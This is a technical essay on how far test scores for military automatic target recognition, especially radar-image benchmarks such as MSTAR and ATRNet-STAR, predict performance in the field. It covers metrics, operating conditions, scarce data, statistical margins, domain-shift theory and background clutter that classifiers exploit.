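# How well training and test data represent the battlefield in military target recognition

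## Target recognition, its data and its scores

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them to a class or type. The objects are mostly vehicles, ships and aircraft, but the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* also includes minefields, tunnels and muzzle flashes. Armed forces want ATR because their drones, aircraft and satellites record far more imagery than analysts can review. In most systems, the software points out where to look and a person still makes the decision.

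Research on radar target recognition goes back to the 1970s. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces its methods from hand-built physical models to neural networks that learn from examples. That change made the example images central to the field. Developers train a network on images whose content they know, test it on further images, and publish the share it gets right. On the older benchmarks that share is now close to 100 percent, but a buyer needs to know how often the software will be right over ground that nobody surveyed beforehand, against vehicles whose crews are trying to hide them.

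### Inputs, outputs and images

An ATR system takes in an image and usually some facts about how the sensor took it, such as the aircraft's position and height, the time, and the distance to the ground. It outputs each object's location in the image and on a map, its probable type, and the probability of that type. Zhou and colleagues describe the classic radar design, which Lincoln Laboratory in the United States proposed in 1993, as having three steps. First, a fast search discards the parts of a large scene that obviously hold no target. A closer look at the remaining patches then separates real targets from natural objects that resemble them. Finally, a classifier decides what each target is.

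Detection, which includes the search and the closer look, determines whether there is a target and where it is. Classification determines what kind of target it is, such as a tank rather than a truck. Identification determines the model, such as a T-72 rather than some other tank, or even the particular vehicle. These terms are used loosely, though. *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions a US programme in which "identifying" a person on foot meant establishing that he carried a large weapon and not a farm tool. An identification rate therefore means little without the list of categories used.

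Most of the images come from optical cameras, infrared cameras and synthetic aperture radar (SAR). Optical cameras record reflected light, so they need daylight, and paint or shadow can break up a vehicle's outline. Infrared cameras record heat, so they work at night, but a vehicle's temperature is uneven. The engine may be far hotter than the ground while the rest of the hull matches the ground, and exhaust can warm the soil so much that it looks like part of the vehicle. SAR is mounted on a moving platform and combines many radar echoes into an image, even through cloud. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists SAR's advantages as long range and round-the-clock use, and its drawbacks as cost, bulk and transmissions that reveal the radar's position.

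A SAR image looks little like a photograph. A tank on grass appears as a cluster of bright points, because corners and flat plates reflect the radar wave straight back and most other surfaces do not. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, which is common in research data, a tank seven metres long spans only about 23 resolution cells. The ground just beyond the tank, where the wave could not reach, appears as a dark patch called the radar shadow. The rest of the image is the grainy grey echo of the grass, which engineers call clutter. *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1995) labels these regions object, shadow and surround.

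The shadow's length on flat ground is the target's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle, which is how steeply the sensor looks down. A vehicle two metres high casts a shadow of about 7.5 metres at 15 degrees and 2 metres at 45 degrees. The bright points also change. Zhou and colleagues point out that even a small change in depression angle, or in azimuth angle (the side from which the sensor sees the target), can alter which parts of a vehicle dominate the echo. Ordinary training doesn't confine a network to the target, so it can also learn from the shadow and the clutter.

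### How developers score a system

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They fit the software to the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of the software, and keep the test set for the final score. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, splits 959 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle into 360 for training, 150 for validation and 449 for testing. Each type has 24 training images and between 21 and 50 test images. For a type with 21 test images, one extra mistake changes the score by almost five percentage points. In a stricter arrangement, an outside body holds a sequestered test set, which the developers never see.

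An invented example shows how the common measures work. A developer tests a system on 500 image patches, of which 50 show a tank, 50 a truck and 400 only clutter.

| Content of the patch | Reported as tank | Reported as truck | Reported as no target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 40 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| Truck | 9 | 33 | 8 | 50 |
| Clutter | 12 | 8 | 380 | 400 |

A table of this form is called a confusion matrix. The rows show the true content, the columns show the system's answers, and the correct answers lie on the diagonal. *Definitions and Performance Measures* stresses that the "true" content is itself often the opinion of a human analyst. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, here (40 + 33 + 380) / 500, or 90.6 percent. This figure makes the system look better than it is, since software that always answered "no target" would reach 80 percent.

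The probability of detection is the share of real targets that the system reports as targets of any kind, here 88 out of 100. The system classified 73 of those 88 correctly, so its accuracy on detected targets is 83 percent. The probability of false alarm is the share of clutter patches that it reported as targets, here 20 out of 400, or 5 percent. Zhou and colleagues call this fraction the "false alarm rate", but many engineers use that term for the number of false alarms per square kilometre, per hour or per image. If the 400 patches came from ten square kilometres, the rate is two per square kilometre, and a flight over a thousand square kilometres would produce about 2,000 false alarms. Very low rates are hard to verify. *Definitions and Performance Measures* estimates that confirming a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would mean checking every object in an area nearly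 the size of Connecticut.

The detection and false alarm figures mean little separately, since a system that declared a target at every pixel would miss no targets but raise many false alarms. Most systems give each candidate a numerical score and report those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold produces more detections but also more false alarms. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the probability of detection against the probability of false alarm. The curve describes the system's performance only on the test set used to produce it.

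Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual measure for systems that must also draw a box around each object. It combines precision, the share of reports that are right, with recall, the share of objects found. In the table, 40 of the system's 61 tank reports were right, a precision of 66 percent, and it found 40 of 50 tanks, a recall of 80 percent. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes. A report counts as right only if its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of ten by ten pixels, offset sideways by three pixels, have an overlap of 70/130, or 0.54. That passes the threshold of 0.50 used for mAP50 but would fail one of 0.55. The stricter mAP50:95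 averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Fokkinga and colleagues report both, mAP50 mainly as a sign of correct classification and mAP50:95 as a sign of exact placement.

Precision depends heavily on how much clutter the test contains. The invented test had four clutter patches per target. If the field had a hundred per target, the same software, with the same error rates, would make about 300 false tank reports from clutter alone, and its precision for tanks would fall from 66 to 11 percent.

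Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the software had attached a confidence of 90 percent to each of its 61 tank reports, it would have been badly overconfident, because only 40 were correct. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, an engineer can treat a score of 0.8 as a probability only with restrictions. Such estimates often assume that all classes are equally common and that the training data in some sense represent the test data, and a display of "tank, 90 percent" does not show the operator these assumptions.

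### Operating conditions

Every number so far depends on the operating conditions, which are everything about the target, surroundings and sensor that can change the image. Target conditions include the direction of the turret, damage, extra equipment, camouflage and, for infrared, how recently the engine ran. Conditions in the surroundings include terrain, vegetation, weather and neighbouring objects. A tree or building can hide part of a vehicle, and in a radar image its echo can also fall on top of the vehicle's, an effect called layover. Sensor conditions include depression angle, resolution, frequency band and polarisation (the orientation of the radio wave).

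Ross and colleagues sort the same influences by how much anyone can find out about them during use. The aircraft's instruments supply the depression angle, and the system has to work out the target's type and orientation. Nobody tries to determine dents, small movements of parts or sensor noise, and a good system should react to them as little as possible.

The number of images needed grows quickly as conditions are combined. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, built the largest public collection of SAR vehicle images, with 40 vehicle types. In one scene, open ground with sandstone, they imaged every type by radar from 12 sides, at four depression angles, in two frequency bands and four polarisations. One image of each combination makes 15,360 images. All of them show stationary vehicles on one kind of ground, and the count does not include variations in damage, camouflage or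 extra equipment.

Researchers distinguish standard operating conditions, where the test images closely match the training images, from extended operating conditions, where they differ in a stated way. Liu and colleagues create a standard test by splitting their images at random, 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. For an extended test, they train only on images taken at a depression angle of 15 degrees and test on images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Whether an image at 45 degrees counts as standard or extended therefore depends on the training images.

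Keydel, Lee and Moore drew up the list of extended conditions in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (1996) to reflect real battlefield scenarios for MSTAR, a US radar programme. The list covers moving parts, different equipment, partial concealment, and differences between vehicles of one type. Later authors adapted the scheme. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 kinds of "standard" trial and more than 33 kinds of "extended" trial in the literature on the MSTAR data set, so two papers that both report success under extended conditions may have tested quite different things. Some engineers also build performance models, which take operating conditions as input and give the probabilities of what an ATR system will report (Ross, Baker and colleagues, *ATR performance modeling concepts*, 2016).

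### Why images are scarce

Limited access is the first obstacle to the obvious remedy of photographing every target under every condition. The vehicles that an army most wants to recognise belong to a possible opponent, who will not provide them for testing. *Autonomous Target Acquisition* (2023), a set of slides from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), lists "denied" and "unavailable" targets as a standing problem. Armed forces also restrict access to imagery from operations for reasons of secrecy, which rules out much of the imagery that does exist. Some objects are also rare, as are some events, such as a launcher preparing to fire.

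According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, collecting sufficiently comprehensive data is often the largest expense in developing an ATR system. It includes aircraft flight hours, the test site, drivers, a ground crew and the rental of foreign military vehicles. In Liu and colleagues' project, eight people spent six months recording images, and 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four months labelling them. The whole project took nearly two years, and all 40 target types in it are civilian. Labelling is slow because interpreting radar images takes training, and Zhou and colleagues warn that even experts make omissions and errors because of weak echoes, layover and similar-looking classes.

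Developers work around the shortage in three ways. One is to use a small amount of measured data, meaning images of real objects recorded by a real sensor. The TNO group, for example, collected its 959 photographs from the web. Web collection works for photographs of well-known vehicles but much less well for radar, because very few fine-grained SAR images of tanks are posted online.

Another way is to use a surrogate target, a real object that stands in for the one of interest, such as a similar vehicle, a replica or a scale model. Liu and colleagues list one laboratory collection of 1,728 radar images of scale-model vehicles. Such images are still measured data from a real sensor, but the surrogate may not represent the target accurately.

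Synthetic data replace recorded images with ones that a physical simulator computes, graphics software renders from 3D models, or a generative model produces. Fokkinga and colleagues used 2,250 rendered images and also trained an image generator on 8 or 24 photographs of each vehicle type, then generated 150 new images of each. What the generator learned about a particular vehicle came largely from those few photographs. AFRL lists the accuracy of 3D models and the properties of materials at the sensor's wavelength among the open problems in simulating radar and infrared images. It also warns that a classifier trained on synthetic images performs worse on real sensor data when the synthetic images do not match that data.

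### From a score to the field

It matters a good deal whether substitutes for real targets are used in training or in testing. Fokkinga and colleagues trained partly on synthetic pictures but tested on real photographs, so their score still measures performance on real vehicles, at least as people photograph them for the web. If the test pictures had also been synthetic, the score would have measured performance only on synthetic vehicles. Surrogates raise the same issue. A system trained on a replica may be tested on the real tank, or it may not encounter the real tank until the war.

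A good test score shows that what the software learned from the training images carries over to the test images. Using that score to predict performance in the field also assumes that the test images resemble what the sensor will meet. *Definitions and Performance Measures* treats this as the external validity of a test. The threats it lists include dead insects on the window in front of an infrared camera, aircraft vibration, a narrow range of operating conditions, and an enemy who changes tactics or sets out decoys. It describes a measured probability of detection as "not an unqualified prediction about the future", because the measurement is predictive only to the extent that future data resemble the test data. The value of a score from few, surrogate or synthetic images therefore depends on how close that resemblance has to be and whether anyone can establish it before the system is in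 use.

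## What a test score can prove in theory

A test set is a sample of the images that one collection method could produce. The score estimates how often the software would be right across all of those images, and statistical theory gives a limit on how far off that estimate is likely to be. The theory gives no limit for images collected any other way without further assumptions.

### The score as a weighted average

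Suppose a tester sorts the images by condition, for example into open ground and woodland. Overall accuracy is the accuracy in each condition multiplied by that condition's share of the images, added up:

accuracy = share₁ × accuracy₁ + share₂ × accuracy₂ + …

A test score averages the software's accuracy in each setting, weighted by the share of test images that the collectors took there. For example, a hypothetical system that recognises 90 percent of vehicles in the open and 30 percent in woodland would score 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 = 87 percent on a test set that is 95 percent open ground. Where half the targets are in woodland, the same software would recognise only 60 percent. The 87 percent is correct for the test set's mix, and a test set ten times as large with the same mix would give about the same score.

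Real gaps between conditions can be wider than that. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on vehicles in the two open scenes of ATRNet-STAR and tested it in the three cluttered ones. The network correctly identified 96.8 percent of held-out images from the training scenes but only 22.8 percent of images from the new scenes. The second figure is a weighted average of 23.9 percent in the factory scene, 22.2 percent in the urban scene, which supplied more than half of the images, and 20.0 percent in woodland. On a test set with 95 percent familiar scenes and 5 percent new ones, this network would have scored about 93 percent.

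Developers can avoid part of the problem by publishing the accuracy for each condition, so that a buyer can recalculate the overall accuracy with different shares. That doesn't help with conditions that nobody tested. If the tested conditions make up 80 percent of what the sensor will meet, and the software is right 97 percent of the time in them, its overall accuracy could be anything from 77.6 percent (always wrong in the rest) to 97.6 percent (always right). The opponent also has some control over the shares. Crews who find out that the invented system fails in woodland will park there, and its accuracy will fall towards 30 percent.

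### Many images of few vehicles

Even under the tested conditions, a score has a margin of error. For n independent images and an accuracy p, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) in either direction. The standard MSTAR test has 3,203 images, so an accuracy of 97 percent has a margin of about 0.6 percentage points.

The formula assumes that each image is independent evidence, which is doubtful here. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), the MSTAR images show ten classes of vehicle from nearly every degree of the circle. Two of the classes, the BMP2 and the T72, come in three variants each, which makes 14 vehicles with about 229 test images apiece. Neighbouring images of one vehicle differ because the grain of a radar image changes when the beam's angle shifts by a few degrees, as Dudgeon explains in *ATR Performance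 Modeling and Estimation* (1998). But they show the same dents and attached equipment, so if the software misreads one, it will probably misread the other.

Shaya calls such images near-duplicates and warns against splitting a collection at random, since that puts close copies in both the training and test sets. The standard test of ATRNet-STAR uses such a split.

Survey researchers, who often question several people in one household or village, correct for this with a quantity called the design effect:

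design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of images per vehicle, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the software's results are across images of the same vehicle. When ρ is 0, these results are no more alike than results for different vehicles. When it is 1, the software gets either all the images of a vehicle right or all of them wrong. The effective sample size is the number of images divided by the design effect, and the margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. The table applies this to 3,203 images of 14 vehicles at 97 percent accuracy, with invented values of ρ.

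| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of images | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,203 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 977 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 23.8 | 135 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 69.3 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 228.8 | 14 | 8.9 |

Even a ρ of 0.1 makes the margin almost five times as wide. That value corresponds to vehicles whose individual accuracies vary around 97 percent with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, which does not seem extreme.

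Adding images of the same vehicles hardly helps, because the effective number of images cannot exceed the number of vehicles divided by ρ, which is 140 for 14 vehicles and a ρ of 0.1. Spreading the same 3,203 images over 140 vehicles would raise the effective number to about 1,000. The same reasoning applies to places. If results on images from the same site are correlated with a ρ of 0.1, a test set recorded entirely at that site counts for at most ten independent images as evidence about other sites. Estimating ρ for sites requires images from more than one site.

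Whether the correction is needed depends on the question. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need for it depends on how the researchers drew the sample or designed the experiment, and that correlation within groups is not a sufficient reason for it. On that view, the margin of 0.6 points can be defended if it describes only further images of the same 14 vehicles. An army wants to know about other vehicles, and for that purpose the sample is the 14 vehicles rather than the images, so the correction is needed.

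Testers of language models face the same problem when exam questions share a text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the results. If the results within a group agree perfectly, each group counts as one observation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this method fails on small test sets because it relies on the central limit theorem, a result about large samples. It proposes a Bayesian model instead, in which each group has its own accuracy, scattered around an overall one. Fourteen vehicles are few enough for this objection to matter. For the eight MSTAR classes with only one vehicle, testers also cannot distinguish the peculiarities of the type from those of the individual vehicle.

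### Tests without errors

The usual formula gives a misleading margin of zero when the software makes no mistakes in the test, because p(1 − p) is then zero. A better calculation uses the chance of getting n independent images right, which is (1 − e)ⁿ if the true error rate is e. That chance falls to 5 percent when e is about 3/n, so after n successes and no failures, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided the sample was larger than 30.

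Software that makes no errors on 300 test images could still have an error rate of 1 percent. If the images show only ten vehicles, and the software gets either all or none of the images of each vehicle right, the results count as only ten successes. By the exact formula, the error rate could then be as high as 26 percent.

For false alarms, the rule applies to area instead of images. Searching ten square kilometres without a false alarm is compatible with a rate of 0.3 per square kilometre. To support a claim of no more than 0.001, the software would have to search 3,000 square kilometres without a false alarm, and that area must be varied for the same reason that the vehicles must be.

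ATR researchers have long known that their error bars are poor or missing. *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics* (2001) describes the common formulas as inaccurate for the small samples and extreme results typical of ATR tests, and provides replacements. Kerekes (2008) complained that researchers often draw ROC curves as exact lines from a modest number of targets and very few false alarms. Even correct error bars would show the uncertainty only for the conditions in the test.

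### More conditions than anyone can photograph

There are far too many conditions to test them all. ATRNet-STAR includes 40 vehicle types, five scenes, four depression angles, two frequency bands and four polarisations. In the urban scene, the radar viewed the vehicles at 5-degree steps, which gives 72 viewing angles. Crossing all of these gives 40 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 72 = 460,800 combinations. The flight plan that Liu and colleagues describe could cover at most 85,248 of them, fewer than one in five, because they used only one band in the urban scene and 30-degree steps everywhere else, and placed only 11 of the 40 vehicle types in woodland and on bare soil. The published total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Shaya found 97,375 distinct images in the public release.

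This count leaves out the state of the target, which for Dudgeon includes details as small as open hatches, fuel drums and toolboxes. Suppose the 40 types were tanks, with eight turret directions, hatches open or shut, fuel drums on or off, toolboxes on or off, a camouflage net or none, and three degrees of concealment. That makes 384 states and brings the total to about 177 million cells. The ATRNet-STAR team took a year and a half, from April 2023 to October 2024, to produce its 97,375 distinct images. At that pace, one image per cell would take about 2,700 years, and by the rule of three, a single success in a cell would prove almost nothing about the error rate there.

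As Dudgeon points out, the surroundings vary even more than the targets do, and they contain vehicles and other objects for which the software has no model. In *Automatic target recognition (ATR) evaluation theory*, Pierson and Ross (2000) compare ATR with commercial uses of pattern recognition, such as reading printed text or inspecting factory products, where engineers know well what the system will encounter. They consider ATR's performance in practice "extraordinarily difficult to estimate".

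A test may not need to fill every cell. A system that recognises a tank from 40 and from 50 degrees will probably recognise it from 45, so a test in some cells is also evidence about their neighbours. Experiments are needed to show how far that evidence extends, and for some conditions the results are discouraging. In Shaya's experiments, networks trained at a single depression angle were right more than 80 percent of the time at that angle. When the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, average accuracy fell to 57 percent.

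It is cheaper to start from a baseline and change one condition at a time. Higdon's 2001 thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology in the United States, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, describes this as the current practice and criticises it for missing combined effects. Suppose camouflage nets lower the probability of detection from 90 to 75 percent, and earth walls around the vehicle do the same. Adding the losses predicts 60 percent for a vehicle with both. The true figure could be 20 percent, but changing one condition at a time would not reveal this because no test would include both.

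Higdon's remedy is a factorial design, which tests the conditions in combination. With three conditions that are each present or absent, this means eight tests instead of four. With ten it means 1,024 instead of 11, so in practice testers choose a fraction of the combinations. If a tester runs only half of the eight combinations, however, the tester cannot separate the effect of camouflage from the joint effect of the other two conditions, and has to assume that the joint effect is small. Higdon demonstrated the benefits of the design on simulated results, not in a real trial. Using synthetic radar data, Stephens, Ross and colleagues (2024) found in *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance* that an informed choice of test conditions measures the gap between training and test conditions more efficiently than an uninformed one.

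Researchers can also calculate performance from a mathematical model of targets and background, and Dudgeon reviewed such models for the US Department of Defense. Models are useful because running software over a large data set may give little insight into situations that the data do not represent. But models need assumptions too, and a common one is that signal strengths follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Real backgrounds often produce very strong echoes more frequently than that distribution allows, so a calculation that relies on it can underestimate the false alarm rate.

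### Rare targets

Precision drops as targets become rarer, so rare targets are an especially severe case of the weighted-average argument. Suppose one object in a thousand is a target, and the software detects 95 percent of targets and wrongly reports 1 percent of other objects. Among 100,000 objects, it reports 95 of the 100 targets and 999 of the 99,900 other objects. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9 percent, are correct.

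Even if the software found every target, only 9 percent of its alarms would still be correct. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises that share to 49 percent, and cutting it to 0.01 percent raises it to 90 percent. But to show a rate of 0.01 percent, a tester would need to run the software on 30,000 independent non-targets without a false alarm.

The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test catches every real case but one healthy person in 13,000 also tests positive, only 4.9 percent of positive results are correct, compared with 100 percent if there were no false positives. If the test catches only 90 percent of real cases, the figure falls slightly further, to 4.5 percent.

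Software can be useful even if only 9 percent of its alarms are correct. It can cut the number of objects an analyst has to check from 100,000 to 1,094 while missing five of the 100 targets. If a weapon acted on the alarms without that check, ten out of eleven would be mistakes. A test in which every image contains a target does not measure what share of alarms would be false, however high the score.

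The calculation also requires non-targets to be countable. Dudgeon notes that it is often hard to define how many separate opportunities for a false alarm an area of ground contains, which is why engineers quote false alarms per unit area or per hour. A rate per unit area avoids this count but depends just as much on the ground, so a rate measured over farmland does not apply to a suburb full of parked lorries.

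### Tuning against one test set

The discussion so far assumes that the test set is independent of the software, which is no longer true once developers look at the test score, change something and test again. If 100 versions of a system all have a true accuracy of 90 percent, their scores on a test set of 450 independent images will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the versions also make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 93.5 percent, and a developer who publishes that score will overstate the system's accuracy by about 3.5 points. Real versions of one system share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but research groups have tuned their methods on the same few public test sets for decades.

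The best evidence on how much this matters comes from ordinary photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of everyday images that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They took new images from the original sources, repeated the original selection steps as closely as they could, and tested a wide range of published models on the results. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

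They divide such a drop into three parts. The first is random variation in drawing the new sample, which they could rule out because 10,000 images give a margin of error of at most one point. The second, the adaptivity gap, comes from tuning to the old test set. The third, the distribution gap, comes from systematic differences between the old and new images.

The newest models lost the least, though they should have lost the most if tuning were the main cause, because they followed the longest run of trial and error. On CIFAR-10, the best model's score fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while an older model's fell from 93.5 to 85.2. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also found that they could almost restore the old ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. They conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and that overuse of the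 test sets explains little of the fall.

This answers the worry about tuning, but only partly for ATR. ImageNet covers a great variety of objects and places, whereas the MSTAR test has 14 vehicles. Many methods score about 99 percent on MSTAR, and the differences between them are smaller than a realistic margin of error, so there is little ranking to preserve. The new photographs also came from the same sources and were collected by the same method, which is a much smaller change than moving from a test range to a war. Rankings look less stable when the scene changes. Shaya compared a network pretrained on photographs with one pretrained on radar images, and they scored within a point of each other on the standard test of ATRNet-STAR. In new scenes, the network pretrained on photographs led by 22.8 to 16.8 percent in Shaya's runs, but the one pretrained on radar images led by 19.5 to 16.5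 percent in the official benchmark. Shaya attributes the reversal to differences in how the two groups trained the networks.

A sequestered test set prevents tuning because developers cannot test against it repeatedly. But if its keepers took it from the same collection as the training images, it does not reduce the distribution gap. The experience of Recht and colleagues suggests that this gap can lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more even when people try hard to avoid it.

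### A bound on the error in new conditions

There is a theorem that relates the error rate on one kind of data to the error rate on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for classifiers with two possible answers, such as "tank" and "no tank". In its basic form, with "test" for the data that developers have and "field" for the data they will meet, it reads:

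field error ≤ test error + ½ × divergence + λ

The test error is the rate of wrong answers on data like the developers' own. The developers can estimate it from labelled images, within the margins already described.

The divergence measures how much test images differ from field images in ways the classifiers under consideration can detect. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of test images and some fraction of field images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs. Calculating it requires no labels, because two classifiers' outputs can be compared without knowing which is right. In practice, engineers approximate it by training another classifier to tell test images from field images. If that classifier is wrong half the time, it cannot distinguish them, and the estimated divergence is zero. If it is wrong 40 percent of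 the time, half the estimated divergence is about 0.2. With a test error of 3 percent and a λ of 0.05, the theorem then guarantees a field error of no more than 28 percent.

The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest sum of test error and field error that any single classifier of the kind under consideration can achieve. When λ is large, no such classifier works well on both test and field data, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the developers' data alone cannot be expected to produce a classifier that works in the field.

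Developers cannot measure λ without labelled field data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states that quantifying it usually requires at least some labels from the new domain. Decoys show why unlabelled images are not enough. Suppose that half the images in both the test data and the field show something that looks like a tank. In the test data, all of these objects are tanks, but in the field 40 percent are decoys that look the same to the sensor. The two sets of images are then indistinguishable and the divergence is zero. Yet a classifier that makes no errors on the test data will be wrong on 20 percent of the field images, and λ is 0.2. Ben-David and colleagues expected such differences in labelling to be small in practice. Their example was a spam filter moved to a new user, who will mostly agree with other users about what is spam, but an opponent who deploys inflatable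 tanks is trying to make the difference as large as possible.

The guarantee is also weak because it covers the worst pair of classifiers, so a harmless difference between test and field images can make it useless. If field images are slightly grainier, a classifier may be able to tell them from test images every time. Half the divergence is then 1, and the theorem allows any error rate up to 100 percent, even if the grain does not affect recognition.

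The full version also has a term for estimating the divergence from a limited number of unlabelled images. This term grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. Even for a very simple classifier with a VC dimension of 10, keeping the term below ten percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes roughly 450,000 unlabelled images from each side. Modern networks are far more flexible, and the formula gives no usable number for them. It is still useful for showing what can and cannot be learned from unlabelled field images.

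Anyone with enough labelled field images to estimate λ could also run the software on them and count its mistakes to estimate the field error directly. With images of 50 independently chosen vehicles and an accuracy of 80 percent, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

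## What a classic radar benchmark really measures

Even without labelled images from the field, researchers can examine which parts of a test set's images produce the score. They have done this most often with MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of US radar images from the 1990s. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that more than half of SAR ATR studies still relied on it.

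### The collection and the standard test

The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) produced MSTAR. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes two data collections, one near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and the other at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Both used Sandia National Laboratory's STARLOS radar at one-foot resolution. The public release contains 17,096 image patches of 22 vehicles and a reference object made of simple geometric shapes.

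The standard test uses ten vehicle types: the T62 and T72 tanks, the armoured vehicles BMP2, BTR60, BTR70 and BRDM2, the 2S1 self-propelled gun, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Each image patch shows a single vehicle at its centre, on flat grassland. Developers train on 3,671 patches taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Both sets show the same 14 individual vehicles. For a few of these, the release also has images at 30 and 45 degrees, which researchers use for extended tests.

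The two-degree difference in depression angle changes the images little. The shadow of a vehicle two metres high grows from 6.5 to 7.5 metres, or by about three resolution cells. The training set has about 262 views of each vehicle, on average one every 1.4 degrees around it, so almost every test image has a counterpart in the training set that shows the same vehicle from nearly the same direction.

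The test also covers only the last step of a recognition system, the classifier, because every patch contains a vehicle. AFRL also released 100 larger scenes of clutter. When Wise and colleagues ran a search program over them, it picked out 1,160 patches that looked like possible targets, including small buildings, trees and fence corners. Their test problems mix such patches with vehicles and treat the truck and the bulldozer as objects that the software should reject. The usual ten-class test includes no clutter patches and treats the truck and the bulldozer as ordinary classes, so its score doesn't measure false alarms.

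Researchers still use this test although modern networks score about 99 percent on it. By 2004, AFRL had listed 150 papers based on the data, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) still calls it a key benchmark. Liu and colleagues say researchers prefer it because it includes the full radar signal with its phase, where many other datasets have only brightness, and because its classes are fairly balanced. After thirty years, there are also many published results to compare with.

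### Ground that gives the vehicle away

In 2004 Schumacher and Rosenbach presented *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* at a NATO symposium, comparing results on MSTAR with results on radar images from the British company QinetiQ. According to Shaya, that paper and another by Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several ATR methods score highly by using clutter that is identical in the training and test images. The researchers also warned against extrapolating from MSTAR results to real conditions.

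Shared clutter helps identify a vehicle only if it differs from one vehicle type to the next. If the grass is taller, thinner or wetter around one vehicle than around another, the two patches reflect radar differently from each other at both 17 and 15 degrees. The classifier can then learn to recognize the parking place instead of the vehicle. A link like this between background and class, created by the way the data were collected, is called a background correlation.

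Nobody outside the programme can say exactly how it arose because, as Shaya notes, the relevant details of the collection are not public. The release combines images from two states and two seasons, and if the radar recorded a target type at only one site, the ground there would help to identify that type. Wise and colleagues saw part of this danger and told users of their test problems not to let the software read the site, time or coordinates from the image files. But a network that has learned what the ground at each site looks like may not need that information.

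A network can also exploit the fact that MSTAR targets are centred. In the QinetiQ images, according to Liu and colleagues, the vehicles are off centre and the background clutter is stronger. Developers can counter the centring in MSTAR by randomly shifting the training images. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues report that their network scored 98.2 percent on the standard test with these shifts and 95.5 percent without them. Shifting the whole image does nothing about the clutter, because the grass moves with the vehicle.

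Later studies found that neural networks use the clutter too. According to Shaya, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a network on clutter alone that was right more than 40 percent of the time in the ten-class test. Heiligers and Huizing (2018) mapped which pixels influenced a network that was 97.6 percent accurate, and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten types.

Shaya's own experiment, the most recent, set the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 patch to zero in both training and testing, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide. A modern network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Any long shadow extending past the blanked square can hardly be the main source of this accuracy. Blanking a smaller square of 64 × 64 pixels leaves much more of the shadow in view, yet accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.9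 percent. A small network trained from scratch on only a frame eight pixels wide was right 39.9 percent of the time.

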